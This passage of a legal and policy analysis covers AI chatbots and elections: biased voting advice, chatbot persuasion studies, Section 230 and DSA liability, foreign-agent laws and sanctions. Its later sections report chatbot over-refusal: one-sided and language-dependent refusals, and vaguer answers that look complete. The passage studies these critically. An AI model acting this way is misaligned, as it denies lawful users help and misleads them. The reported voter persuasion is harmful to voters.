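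In more than 56 per cent of cases the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. For one chatbot the share was above 80 per cent. Several other parties, including the Christian Democrats, almost never came first, even when the voter profile matched their positions exactly. The authority described a vacuum-cleaner effect, in which the chatbots drew left-leaning voters to one party and right-leaning voters to the other. It warned people against using chatbots for voting advice and called on the companies to prevent such use.

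The design is strong because each profile had a known right answer, but it is less realistic because few voters type in a full set of positions. The results show a distortion but do not show intent. A plausible cause is that the two parties featured heavily in the models' training text. The results apply to 2025 models. More capable models might match profiles better, but the study provides no evidence of this, and a new test would be needed.

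Earlier studies tested factual accuracy rather than advice. In 2023 AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, two European non-profits, asked Microsoft's Bing Chat about elections in Switzerland and two German states. About a third of its answers contained factual errors, including wrong election dates and invented scandals about candidates. In early 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, an American research collaboration, had election officials and other experts rate five models' answers to 26 questions voters might ask, and they judged about half the answers inaccurate. Some companies objected that the testers had used an API rather than the consumer apps, which had additional safeguards. All of these models are now obsolete, so their error rates are not evidence about current models.

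A chatbot can also persuade voters without making obvious mistakes. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had Americans discuss the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot instructed to support one candidate. The version supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters nearly four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and similar experiments in Canada and Poland found larger effects. The participants knew they were talking to an AI. A foreign state that controlled a popular chatbot could therefore influence voters without using fake accounts. This risk falls more naturally under a duty to assess the whole service than under any rule about individual posts.

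Poor voting advice and covert persuasion by a designated chatbot both fall under the DSA's category of effects on elections. OpenAI will have to consider them in its first risk assessment, and X should already be doing so for Grok. The Commission has not designated Claude or Mistral's chatbot, so their providers currently have no such duty under the DSA, though the AI Act may require them to test their models for manipulation.

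### Frontier-AI laws in the United States, and Australia and Taiwan

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, resembles the AI Act's systemic-risk rules in form. Developers of the largest models must publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report critical incidents. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving such things as weapons, cyberattacks or an AI that escapes control. Swinging an election does not meet this definition. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, focuses similarly on physical and financial catastrophe. An American developer could comply with both laws without testing whether its model manipulates voters.

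Neither Australia nor Taiwan imposes a general duty to assess election risks. Both governments abandoned platform bills that might have created one. In December 2025 Australia also dropped its plan for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI and chose to rely mainly on existing laws. Taiwan's AI Basic Act directs the government to develop a way to classify AI risks. That could eventually lead to duties for companies, but the Act does not yet impose any. The provider in the running example would have to test its chatbot for harmful manipulation because it sells the product in Europe. Taiwanese and Australian voters would benefit only if the company applied the results everywhere.

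## Legal protections for hosts and the reach of each law across borders

A provider whose conduct fits the wording of an election law may still have two defenses. It can argue that it only hosts what its customers make, which most legal systems protect to some extent, or that the country has no jurisdiction over a company based elsewhere.

### Section 230 and the word "another"

In the United States, Section 230 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". The candidate in the running example would therefore probably lose a lawsuit against the social network that carried the faked confession. The Congressional Research Service notes that the protection does not cover information that a service developed itself.

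Whether *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* protects an AI company depends largely on the word "another", because the law covers information provided by "another information content provider". It defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. An AI company that is partly responsible for a clip is therefore one of its providers, and the clip does not come solely from someone else.

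The argument for protection is that the contractor chose which candidate to accuse and of what crime, and the model generated content only on request. Courts usually ask whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful, and the provider would answer that the lie came from its customer. Section 230 also protects makers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which loosely describes a language model. The law firm Crowell & Moring points to *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a federal court in California held that X kept its protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts, though removing a user's post is very different from writing one.

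The argument against protection is that a one-sentence prompt can produce a minute of video, with the model supplying the face, voice and wording that make the confession convincing. Some companies may reply that a model only remixes text that other people wrote. An article in the Daily Journal, a Californian legal newspaper, says this defence should fail if the false claim did not exist anywhere until the chatbot produced it. GZERO Media quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch, who suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that AI that writes poetry and polemics goes beyond picking or digesting content, though his remark was not a ruling.

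The answer may depend on how much the customer wrote. A finished comment that the contractor pastes in for spelling corrections is still the contractor's, but if the contractor asks for 50 comments from worried parents, the model wrote them.

The closest ruling is *Bouck v. Meta*, which Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) analyses. Victims of an investment fraud sued Meta because the scammers had allegedly used its AI tool to write and illustrate their advertisements. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He reasoned that the language was Meta's creation, even though the tool would not have produced it without the scammers. On the same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, he dismissed a similar suit that complained only about how Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements.

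On this reasoning, the AI provider in the running example is in Meta's position in *Bouck*, and the social network is in Meta's position in *Suddeth*. The reseller might have a stronger defense than the provider, because if it only passes on output from another company's model, it can argue that the information came from "another" content provider.

*Bouck* is weak precedent because Seeborg had to assume that the victims' allegations were true, and in June he dismissed the case because federal securities law barred it. Meta had argued that no human noticed the fraud because software reviewed the advertisements, but Seeborg replied that giving the job to software did not let Meta claim ignorance. If other courts agreed, the provider's knowledge might date from the day its software flagged the contractor, not from the day its abuse team read the comments.

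Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions, so it is no defence against charges of violating Section 951 or wilfully breaching FARA or sanctions. It matters mainly in civil suits and against state laws, such as the Californian platform law in *Kohls v. Bonta*. Even there it may not spare a company a trial, because a federal appeals court held in *California v. Meta* in August 2026 that a company cannot immediately appeal when a judge rejects its Section 230 defence. Cope (2026) criticises the ruling in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. According to Fortune (2025), Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to exclude AI companies from Section 230, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it.

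### Defamation and product liability suits

Most AI companies have not relied on Section 230 so far. *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a survey by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, found that courts were deciding many chatbot cases under ordinary defamation, negligence and product liability law.

OpenAI won the first major defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in a Georgia court in May 2025. The judge held that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable reader would have taken its false output as fact, and that OpenAI's work to reduce such errors showed it had not been negligent.

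Google has had less success against Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who alleges that its chatbots falsely told people he had been accused of sexual assault and had joined the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. In its motion, Google argued that he had not adequately alleged damages, publication to anyone else, or actual malice, meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded that possibility. It did not raise Section 230 there and assumed, for that motion only, that AI output can be defamatory. Judge Meghan Adams let the case continue in July 2026. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) stressed that Delaware requires very little of a complaint at this stage and took no position on whether such claims will succeed.

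The candidate in the running example would have a harder case than Starbuck. Google's chatbots allegedly misled their users, whereas the provider gave the confession to one customer who knew it was false, so the candidate would have to hold the provider responsible for what the contractor did next. As a public figure, the candidate would also have to prove actual malice. Starbuck says he had been warning Google since December 2023, but for the first two weeks nobody at the provider knew the clip existed.

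Product liability claims do not always require the company to know about a particular user. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a teenager who died by suicide sued the maker of the chatbot he had been using. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway held that the company plausibly owed users a duty of care, because the risks of a chatbot that imitates a person were foreseeable. A provider could foresee election deception too, but product liability law mostly compensates people for injury and property damage, not for harm to their reputation or the loss of an election.

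Knowledge still matters in newer cases about violence. A widow is suing OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, claiming that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replies that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. An abuse team that has read the contractor's comments could not claim to be unaware of a campaign against a candidate.

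Social networks remain better protected. In November 2026, New York's highest court held that they were not liable for the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo (Goldman, 2026, *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*).

### Whether model output is protected speech

The First Amendment could protect a provider even if Section 230 does not, but American courts have not settled whether model output is speech. In *Garcia*, Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center. She did let the company assert its users' right to receive the output.

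In a brief in that case, TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued that output is not speech because a model has no intent to express anything. FIRE (2025), a free speech group, warned that without protection the government would have almost unlimited power over what AI systems may tell people. The argument based on users' rights seems stronger for a provider, since a court would not have to decide whether software can speak. But it is less useful in the running example, because a customer has little right to obtain a defamatory fake.

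A Minnesota law may lead to the first important appeal. Since August 2026 it has barred software developers and website operators from letting users generate realistic fake nude images of identifiable people. Unlike most election deepfake laws, it regulates the company that supplies the tool. xAI sued on First Amendment grounds and told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

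In September a district judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI nudification, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. On 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). If xAI wins on free speech grounds, a state would find it very hard to require video generators to refuse fakes of politicians, because political speech gets stronger protection than sexual images. If Minnesota wins, it would still be unclear whether a state could require this.

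### Hosting rules in the EU, Australia and Taiwan

Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act protects a service from liability for storing information "provided by a recipient of the service". The service keeps this protection only if it does not know the content is illegal or, once it knows, acts quickly to remove it. A chatbot company's customers clearly provide the prompts it stores, but the model's replies are harder to fit into that wording, and the Act's recitals exclude information that comes from the service itself.

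A Munich court held that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, were Google's own content, according to Techdirt. The court issued a temporary injunction after the summaries falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google could not blame a user for those errors, whereas the provider in the running example could point to a contractor who ordered the lie. Even if Article 6 did protect the provider, it would not remove the separate duty to mark the clip as AI-made.

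Australia's Online Safety Act shields companies that host material in Australia from state laws and judge-made law if they do not know the nature of the material. It does not displace federal offences, so it is no defence to a foreign interference charge. Several states have also given online intermediaries a defence to defamation claims, but it excludes the author or originator of the material, which may include a company whose model wrote it. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) mentions an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had been in prison for bribery. No Australian court appears to have ruled on a defamation claim like this.

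Taiwan's legal protection for hosts covers only copyright. Against other charges, a provider there has to rely on the limits of each offence, mainly what its staff knew and whether the provider published anything.

### When the law applies to a provider abroad

A company does not need an office in a country to come under its laws:

| Law | What brings in a company abroad | Local representative |
|---|---|---|
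| EU AI Act | Selling in the EU, or use of a system's output there | Required for general-purpose models, except open-source ones without systemic risk |
| EU Digital Services Act | Offering an online intermediary service to people in the EU | Required |
| EU political advertising regulation | Advertisements shown in the EU or aimed at its citizens | Required |
| US Foreign Agents Registration Act | Covered activity in the United States | Not required |
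| US sanctions | Causing an American company to breach them | Not required |
| Australian foreign interference offences | A result of the conduct in Australia | Not required |
| Taiwanese election and infiltration crimes | Conduct or a result in Taiwan | Not required |

The AI Act's test of "output used in the Union" is the broadest of these as written, but the Commission would not apply it to a developer that could not foresee the use in Europe. The test also covers AI systems but not models on their own, so a developer that never offers its model in the EU has no duty to test it for manipulation, even if somebody else uses it on European voters.

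A representative gives regulators someone to contact, and under the Digital Services Act they can hold the representative liable for the company's breaches. But a company that ignores the law can also fail to appoint one, and a fine is then difficult to collect because courts generally do not enforce another country's penalties. The SPEECH Act, a 2010 American statute, also bars American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that conflict with the First Amendment or Section 230. If a German court ordered a Californian provider to compensate the candidate, the candidate might be able to collect only from the company's assets outside the United States.

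Courts also limit the reach of their own orders. In 2024 Australia's online safety regulator asked the Federal Court to make X hide a video of a stabbing from users everywhere, because Australians could get around a local block with a virtual private network. The judge declined to extend a temporary order to that effect, partly because other countries would probably ignore it.

Taiwan also has difficulty enforcing its laws abroad, because few governments recognise it and Beijing is unlikely to help it prosecute Chinese propagandists. Its mutual legal assistance agreement with the United States could help prosecutors obtain an American provider's logs. Taiwan can also block access to the services of a company that won't respond. In December 2025 it ordered internet providers to block the Chinese app Xiaohongshu for a year, citing fraud cases and the company's failure to answer its requests.

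### The restrictions on DeepSeek

The case of the Chinese company DeepSeek shows what regulators can do to an AI provider with no local office. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model as a free app and published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Governments acted within weeks, mostly over data security rather than elections.

Italy's data protection authority asked how DeepSeek's app handled Italians' personal data. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority rejected this and ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. DeepSeek cooperated more in South Korea, where it suspended downloads in February 2025 and resumed them in April after changing its privacy practices.

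In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner tried another route and reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. Reporting an app to the app stores is useful because the companies that run them have European offices and money at stake, but those companies assess the reports themselves.

Taiwan, Australia and several American states banned DeepSeek from government systems. These rules restrict what public employees use, but everyone else can still open an account. The bans would not have stopped a contractor from using DeepSeek to write comments about a Taiwanese candidate.

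The United States has a stronger power under the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. It covers apps on which people can see content from other users, so it does not cover an ordinary chatbot but might cover a Chinese video generator with a public feed.

None of these measures affected the published weights. Anyone who had downloaded R1 could keep running it, and American companies offered it from their own servers. One of them, Perplexity, retrained a version to answer questions about topics censored in China. A regulator can order a website to stop offering a model, and the AI Act lets the Commission require a recall, but neither an order nor a recall can delete the copies on private machines.

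### Applying these limits to the running example

In the first case, the provider is a Californian company with a subsidiary in Dublin, and the election is in an EU country. The provider probably cannot rely on the hosting exemption for the clip. EU rules apply to the provider, and regulators can collect fines from its European business.

If the provider is instead a Chinese company with no office abroad, the same rules may apply, but regulators could collect little from it. The reseller is then a more useful target, particularly if it has a European office and customer records. Regulators could ask app stores to remove the provider's app, but the contractor would still have access through the reseller's API.

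If the contractor downloaded the video model and ran it privately, no provider has an account to close or a log to hand over. The candidate would have to rely on platforms to remove the clip and on police to find the contractor.

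## How these laws can be used against lawful speech

All of these laws are hard to enforce against a contractor abroad who works through fake accounts. Officials can act within days against a charity, a newspaper or a city councillor, because each has an office and a bank account. Some governments have used foreign influence laws against their critics this way, and several democratic governments have proposed laws worded loosely enough to allow it.

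### Registration as a stigma

Georgia's ruling party, Georgian Dream, claims that its 2025 Foreign Agents Registration Act mirrors the American one, according to The Messenger, an English-language newspaper in Tbilisi. A 2024 law already required non-profits and media outlets to register as "serving the interests of a foreign power" if more than 20 per cent of their funding came from abroad. The Council of Europe's human rights commissioner observed that both laws still apply, although the government had presented the 2025 act as a replacement. The 2025 act requires groups to register, file detailed reports and label all their materials, and violations carry up to five years in prison.

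Georgia's related financial measures have done at least as much damage. The Messenger's *Human Rights Watch* (2026), which summarises the campaign group's July report, describes how the authorities froze the accounts of 12 independent groups in 2025 during an investigation into alleged sabotage. One group had funding through the end of 2026 but could not spend it. Foreign donors also need government approval for their grants, and officials rejected a British-funded project to monitor elections. In December, Human Rights Watch announced that it had intervened at the European Court of Human Rights, where 120 Georgian civil society groups and 16 media outlets are challenging the 2024 law (*Georgia*, 2026).

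Georgian Dream defends the laws as transparency measures. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, accepted that the laws' stated aim was to prevent undue foreign influence, but found the 2025 act imprecise and its terminology stigmatising. InterPressNews' *Venice Commission publishes opinion on the “Foreign Agents Registration” law* reports that the commission also said the Anti-Corruption Bureau, which enforces the act, had too much discretion and too little independence. The party's Levan Makhashvili replied that it had "not sought the commission's opinion", according to JAMnews' *We definitely won't repeal the laws*.

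Governments that defend their laws as copies of FARA have a better defence than it first appears, because FARA's own wording is extremely broad. American non-profits are fairly safe mainly because the Justice Department usually reads the statute narrowly and independent judges can overrule the department, and a country does not gain either protection by copying the statute.

Russia's 2012 law labelled groups as foreign agents if they received any foreign money and engaged in loosely defined "political activity", without requiring evidence that a donor directed them. In *Ecodefence and Others v. Russia* (2022), a case brought by 73 organisations, the European Court of Human Rights found that the law violated their freedom of association and that the label was unjustified and likely to deter and stigmatise them. In *Kobaliya and Others v. Russia* (2024), the court also ruled against the law's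 later extension to journalists and other individuals. Russia had left the Council of Europe by then and ignored the judgment.

After the EU's highest court struck down its registration law for foreign-funded groups in 2020, Hungary set up a Sovereignty Protection Office, which began work in 2024. The office could investigate anyone whose activities might serve foreign interests and influence voters. It soon opened inquiries into the Hungarian branch of Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, and the investigative news site Átlátszó. The government pointed out that the office could not fine anyone, and that the opposition's 2022 campaign had received money from an American group. But the office could publish accusations that its targets had no effective way to appeal. The European Commission took Hungary to court in October 2024, arguing that the law that created the office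 breached rights to privacy, free expression and association. The court had not ruled by the start of 2026.

American judges have been more willing to accept labels. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), Barry Keene, a Californian state senator, wanted to show three Canadian films about acid rain and nuclear war that the Justice Department had classed as "political propaganda" under FARA. He submitted evidence, including a poll, that showing them with that label would hurt his chances of re-election. The Supreme Court upheld the term by five votes to three, reasoning that Congress had defined it neutrally to include accurate advocacy, and that Keene was free to add his own explanation. Justice Harry Blackmun argued in dissent that audiences hear the ordinary meaning of "propaganda", not the statutory one. Congress replaced the phrase with "informational materials" in 1995, which suggests it came to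 agree with Blackmun.

### Choosing whom to investigate

A broad law also lets officials choose their targets. The US attorney general, Pam Bondi, issued the February 2025 memo that reserved criminal FARA charges for espionage-like conduct. She also closed the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, in part to end the risk of "abuses of prosecutorial discretion". In September President Trump signed NSPM-7, a memorandum on political violence. It directed the FBI-led terrorism task forces to pursue FARA and money-laundering charges against non-governmental organisations and Americans with close ties to foreign governments, foundations or "influence networks", according to *FARA Enforcement in 2025*, a review by the law firm Mayer Brown. The memorandum listed anti-capitalism among the common threads of the violence.

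The two documents are consistent in principle, because a group that secretly worked for a foreign power to organise violence would meet the criteria in both. But together they relax the law for lobbyists and direct investigators towards activists and their funders. Even an investigation that ends without charges can harm a group, which has to pay lawyers and may lose donors.

The record of prosecutions is more mixed. In July 2025 prosecutors dropped the foreign-agent counts against Henry Cuellar, a Democratic congressman, citing the Bondi memo. They kept the case against Sue Terry, a former CIA analyst whom they accuse of working for South Korea. Terry argued that prosecutors unfairly singled her out for work allegedly done for a close ally, and the Justice Department answered that FARA covers any undisclosed foreign principal. Mayer Brown suggests that the administration may be more reluctant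 to prosecute elected officials, which would not be a simply partisan pattern.

Non-profits are also more exposed than companies because they usually cannot use the commercial exemption. In October 2024 the FARA Unit told a consultant to register for urging tougher sanctions on foreign fossil fuels on behalf of a foreign campaign group. It rejected the argument that the whole world would benefit. *Foreign Agents Registration Act*, a collection by ICNL, a group that supports civil society law, says officials have repeatedly "weaponized" the statute against non-profits and activists. But it also lists opinions in which the unit cleared a non-profit that took a foreign grant without taking direction, and a journalist whose travel to a conference a foreign government was paying for.

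### Taiwan's fines for advocating war

Taiwan's government faces a real threat, and the elected opposition can stop its bills. In March 2025 the interior ministry sent deportation notices to three Chinese women married to Taiwanese citizens over online videos that supported or alluded to a Chinese military takeover. One of them, Liu Zhenya, asked the Taipei High Administrative Court to suspend the decisions against her while she contested them, and the court refused (臺北高等行政法院, *114年度停字第17號*).

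The Cabinet responded to the episode with a bill (Bruyas, 2025). It would amend the National Security Act to fine anyone who publicly advocates or supports war against Taiwan, or the use of non-peaceful means to end its sovereignty. Fines would range from NT$100,000 to NT$1 million (about US$3,200 to US$32,000), and the interior ministry would decide on breaches after consulting other agencies. The bill would also require internet companies to help remove content that endangers national security (TVBS News, *Taiwan targets war advocates with fines up to NT$1 million*, 2026).

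It would still permit people to advocate peaceful unification, which makes it much narrower than the amendment that DPP legislator Wang Ting-yu proposed in 2020. According to the Taipei Times (2020), that amendment would have banned all promotion of unification and fined people up to NT$50,000 for displaying China's flag.

Critics have nevertheless identified many cases in which it is unclear whether the law would apply. Liao Hsien-hsiang, a KMT legislator, asked whether the fines might apply to art and wordplay, or to somebody who calls Taiwan the 51st American state. May Chin, an independent, thought they could apply to a discussion of the risks of war. At a hearing in March 2026, Wang Chih-sheng of the Central Police University said the law should ban only calls for an invasion and expressly exclude policy debate and academic analysis. Another academic, Liao Yi-ming, called the draft a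 "blank check" because officials would not have to prove malice. Clarence Chou, a lawyer quoted in Domino Theory's *The brewing fight over free speech in Taiwan*, worried less about the people fined than about those who would stay quiet because they could not tell what the law prohibited.

Defenders of the bill can cite Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Taiwan adopted into its own law in 2009 and which requires the law to prohibit "any propaganda for war". The lawyer Fu Hsin-yi argued that treason law applies too late, only once somebody is colluding with an enemy to wage war. Ma Shih-yuan, a deputy interior minister, dismissed fears for free speech as "an unrealistic and impractical fantasy". Officials also promised that the fines would apply only to public statements.

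The treaty justifies some kind of ban, but not letting a ministry decide what it covers. Wang Chih-sheng's proposed exclusions would address many of the objections without weakening the ban on calling for an invasion. In April 2026 a committee shelved the clause and sent it to negotiations between the parties, the Taipei Times reported. Wang Ting-yu and other legislators revived the idea in November, proposing the same maximum fine and a power to block websites in serious cases, according to the Taiwanese edition of the Epoch Times.

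People make similar objections to the proposed changes to the Anti-Infiltration Act. Bonnie Yushih Liao of Tamkang University argued in the Taipei Times that Taiwan was copying Australia's criminal penalties without its register of foreign influence, and that loose terms such as "pre-candidates" would discourage people from entering politics. Liao would rather make foreign funding visible. Georgia's experience suggests that a register needs an independent administrator as well as clear definitions.

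Su Chiao-hui, one of the DPP legislators behind the changes, says the aim is to close gaps, not to criminalise ordinary politics. Courts have found genuine cases of interference, including one described in Focus Taiwan's *Chinese spouse convicted of aiding TPP, Ko campaign on Beijing's orders*. Contacts in China instructed a woman to support one opposition politician and then cultivate another. She organised foreign spouses behind a candidate for mayor of Taipei, which would have been ordinary campaigning without the instructions. Prosecutors obtained the conviction under the existing law, so it shows that the threat is real but is only limited evidence that wider definitions are needed.

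### A councillor's forged document

On 21 August 2026, three months before the local elections, Taipei prosecutors indicted Hou Han-ting, a city councillor from the small pro-unification New Party. The charges concerned a January 2024 press conference at which Hou, then running for the legislature, presented what he said was a DPP plan to enlist government agencies and the media in its campaign. According to Focus Taiwan's *Taipei councilor indicted for alleged election law violations* (2026), prosecutors concluded that the document was a forgery, partly because it contained simplified Chinese characters and named a body that the DPP said had never existed.

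A former legislator told prosecutors that he had warned Hou the document might be fake. Hou said he had checked it with another former legislator, but prosecutors found that their messages dated from after the press conference. Hou denies the charges. Newtalk reported that a council candidate from a rival party called checking facts a basic requirement.

The case against Hou is a weak example of persecution, since the evidence of carelessness is strong and a court will decide the case. But it shows how broadly the offence can be applied. Prosecutors say Hou deliberately failed to verify the document, which is easier to prove than that he knew it was false. They have not said who forged it or alleged any foreign direction. An opposition politician who receives a genuine leak now has a reason to hold it back until after the vote, because the ruling party may be the only one able to authenticate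 it.

### Official pressure and withdrawn bills

Governments can also suppress speech without prosecuting the speaker, by putting pressure on platforms. In 2022, Taiwan's communications regulator proposed a Digital Intermediary Services Act modelled on the EU's DSA. Agencies would have asked a court to order the removal of unlawful content. While the court was deciding, an agency could have required a platform to attach a warning to the post for up to 30 days, by which time most political posts are forgotten. Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation* reports that the government withdrew the bill because of public concern about censorship.

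Australia's bill on misinformation and disinformation was introduced in September 2024 and abandoned that November. It would have let the media regulator approve industry codes, impose standards and seek fines of up to 5 per cent of a platform's worldwide turnover. The bill covered content that was "reasonably verifiable" as false, misleading or deceptive and reasonably likely to contribute to serious harm, including harm to elections. It excluded satire and professional news, and generally would not have let the regulator order the removal of individual posts.

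The government presented that limit as its main reassurance, but it did not satisfy critics, including the Australian Human Rights Commission. A platform deciding whether a claim about a hospital budget was misleading would have risked a fine for leaving the claim up but no penalty for deleting it. The government dropped the bill when it could not find enough votes in the Senate.

The same concern underlies the American quarrel with the EU. Speaking in Munich in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance criticized Europe's treatment of free speech and cited Romania's annulled election. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA. Later that month the US State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. They included Thierry Breton, the former commissioner responsible for the DSA, and leaders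 of groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

The X fine is poor evidence of censorship because it concerned misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and researchers' access to data. Breton's conduct is better evidence. In August 2024 he published a letter reminding Elon Musk of X's legal duties hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, on the platform. The Commission said it had not approved the timing or wording. Nobody removed anything, but a regulator with the power to fine a company had commented on a political interview before it took place.

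In 2024 The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, tried to measure over-removal by having lawyers review comments that had disappeared from Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden. Between about 88 and more than 99 per cent were legal, depending on the country and platform. These figures do not show that the law caused the removals, because the researchers could not tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted the comments, and platforms may lawfully remove spam and insults.

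### Sanctions on commentators

The EU has used its sanctions on Russian influence operations against people whose recorded conduct is largely publishing. In May 2025 the Council sanctioned Hüseyin Doğru, a journalist in Berlin, alleging that his media company had close links to Russian state propaganda. Doğru says the EU is punishing him for his reporting on Palestinians. In December the Council sanctioned Jacques Baud, a retired Swiss colonel living in Brussels, calling him a mouthpiece for pro-Russian propaganda and mentioning his theory that Ukraine had arranged its own invasion to join NATO.

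The theory is absurd, but expressing it is generally lawful in EU countries. The Council says it lists people for taking part in a foreign state's manipulation campaign, not for their opinions, and that they can challenge the listing at the EU's General Court. These challenges are slow. In April 2024 the court annulled the original listings of two Russian bankers, Petr Aven and Mikhail Fridman, two years after the Council froze their assets.

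Listing commentators also creates a problem for AI companies. If access to a model counts as an economic resource, a provider may have to refuse Baud an account even if he wants help with a letter to his landlord. A cautious company will refuse, because it can be penalized for serving a listed person but usually not for turning one away.

### One rule for every user

When a platform deletes a post, readers may notice and the author can publish the text elsewhere, but when a model refuses to write something, there is no text to publish or miss. The refusal also applies to everyone who makes a similar request, including the customers of every app built on that model.

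The provider in the running example might react to the contractor's campaign by refusing to write batches of comments in the voices of local residents. That would have hindered the contractor, but it would also stop a party volunteer who wants sample letters for supporters to adapt, a novelist writing a scene at a town meeting, and a trainer preparing exercises for fact-checkers.

Even an accurate filter will block many more lawful users than covert operators if operators are rare. If a million customers ask for political writing during a campaign and 100 of them work for covert operations, a filter that catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly stops 1 per cent of everyone else will block about 10,000 lawful users, or about 111 for each operator caught. Lawful users can also show signs of foreign origin. Investigators in Taiwan looked for simplified characters and mainland locations, but a Chinese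 dissident in exile or a Chinese spouse in Taipei may show the same signs.

A provider can also give a shorter or vaguer answer, or leave out one side of an argument. Users who get a refusal know to try another model, but an answer that leaves something out looks complete to them.

Officials have begun to press AI companies directly over unflattering answers about political leaders. In February 2024 an Indian minister said that an answer from Google's Gemini about Prime Minister Narendra Modi had broken Indian law. Soon afterwards the government advised companies to seek permission before releasing unreliable models, a demand it dropped within weeks. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded records from four AI companies after chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Companies can avoid such complaints by having their chatbots decline to discuss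 politicians.

### What researchers have measured

Google did something close to that in 2024, when it restricted Gemini's answers to election questions and directed users to its search engine. Google had announced the policy for the American election before the Indian dispute, so the minister's complaint was probably not the cause.

Such restrictions can be uneven across languages. The non-profit AI Forensics tested Microsoft's Copilot the same year and found that it declined roughly nine in ten election questions in English but fewer than a third in German. The researchers Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh found that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, was especially likely to refuse questions about Vladimir Putin when they asked in Russian, so Russian speakers looking for an alternative to state media got the least help.

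Other studies tested whether refusals depend on opinion. In early 2024 The Future of Free Speech gave six chatbots 140 requests for lawful posts on controversial subjects, and they refused about 40 per cent. All six refused to write a post opposing transgender women's participation in women's sports, while most agreed to write one supporting it. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that gave models the same task from two opposing political positions. Across 1,350 pairs, refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9 per cent for Llama 4, with Anthropic's own models at 3 to 5 per cent. Anthropic's requests were more ordinary, so the lower refusal rates do not show how much companies improved.

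Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Cui and colleagues (2024) tested this with harmless prompts that sound dangerous and found a rank correlation of nearly 0.9 across 32 models. Developers have since reduced the problem, but a provider that quickly tightens its election rules should still expect to block some lawful uses.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a law. The clearest example of state rules shaping a model's answers is in China. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused to answer 36 per cent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3 per cent. China's rules demand much more than any law in Taiwan, the United States, Australia or the EU, but the comparison shows that a government can change which questions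 millions of people can get answered by regulating a few companies.

### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Example | Main weakness | Does it help a user whom a model refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court order | Poland's 24-hour election procedure | Officials may act informally or before the ruling | No, because the company needs no order to refuse |
| Proof of intent | Taiwan's offence of spreading election falsehoods | Prosecutors may treat a failure to check as intent | Indirectly, by reducing the company's fear of liability |
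| Satire exception | The AI Act's lighter label for evident satire | Somebody has to recognise the joke | Only if the company builds it into its rules |
| Appeal | The DSA's complaint procedures | Often too slow for an election | Possibly for a closed account, probably not for a refused prompt |
| Sunset clause | EU sanctions listings, which the Council must renew | Renewal becomes routine | Only if the company reviews its rules when the law expires |

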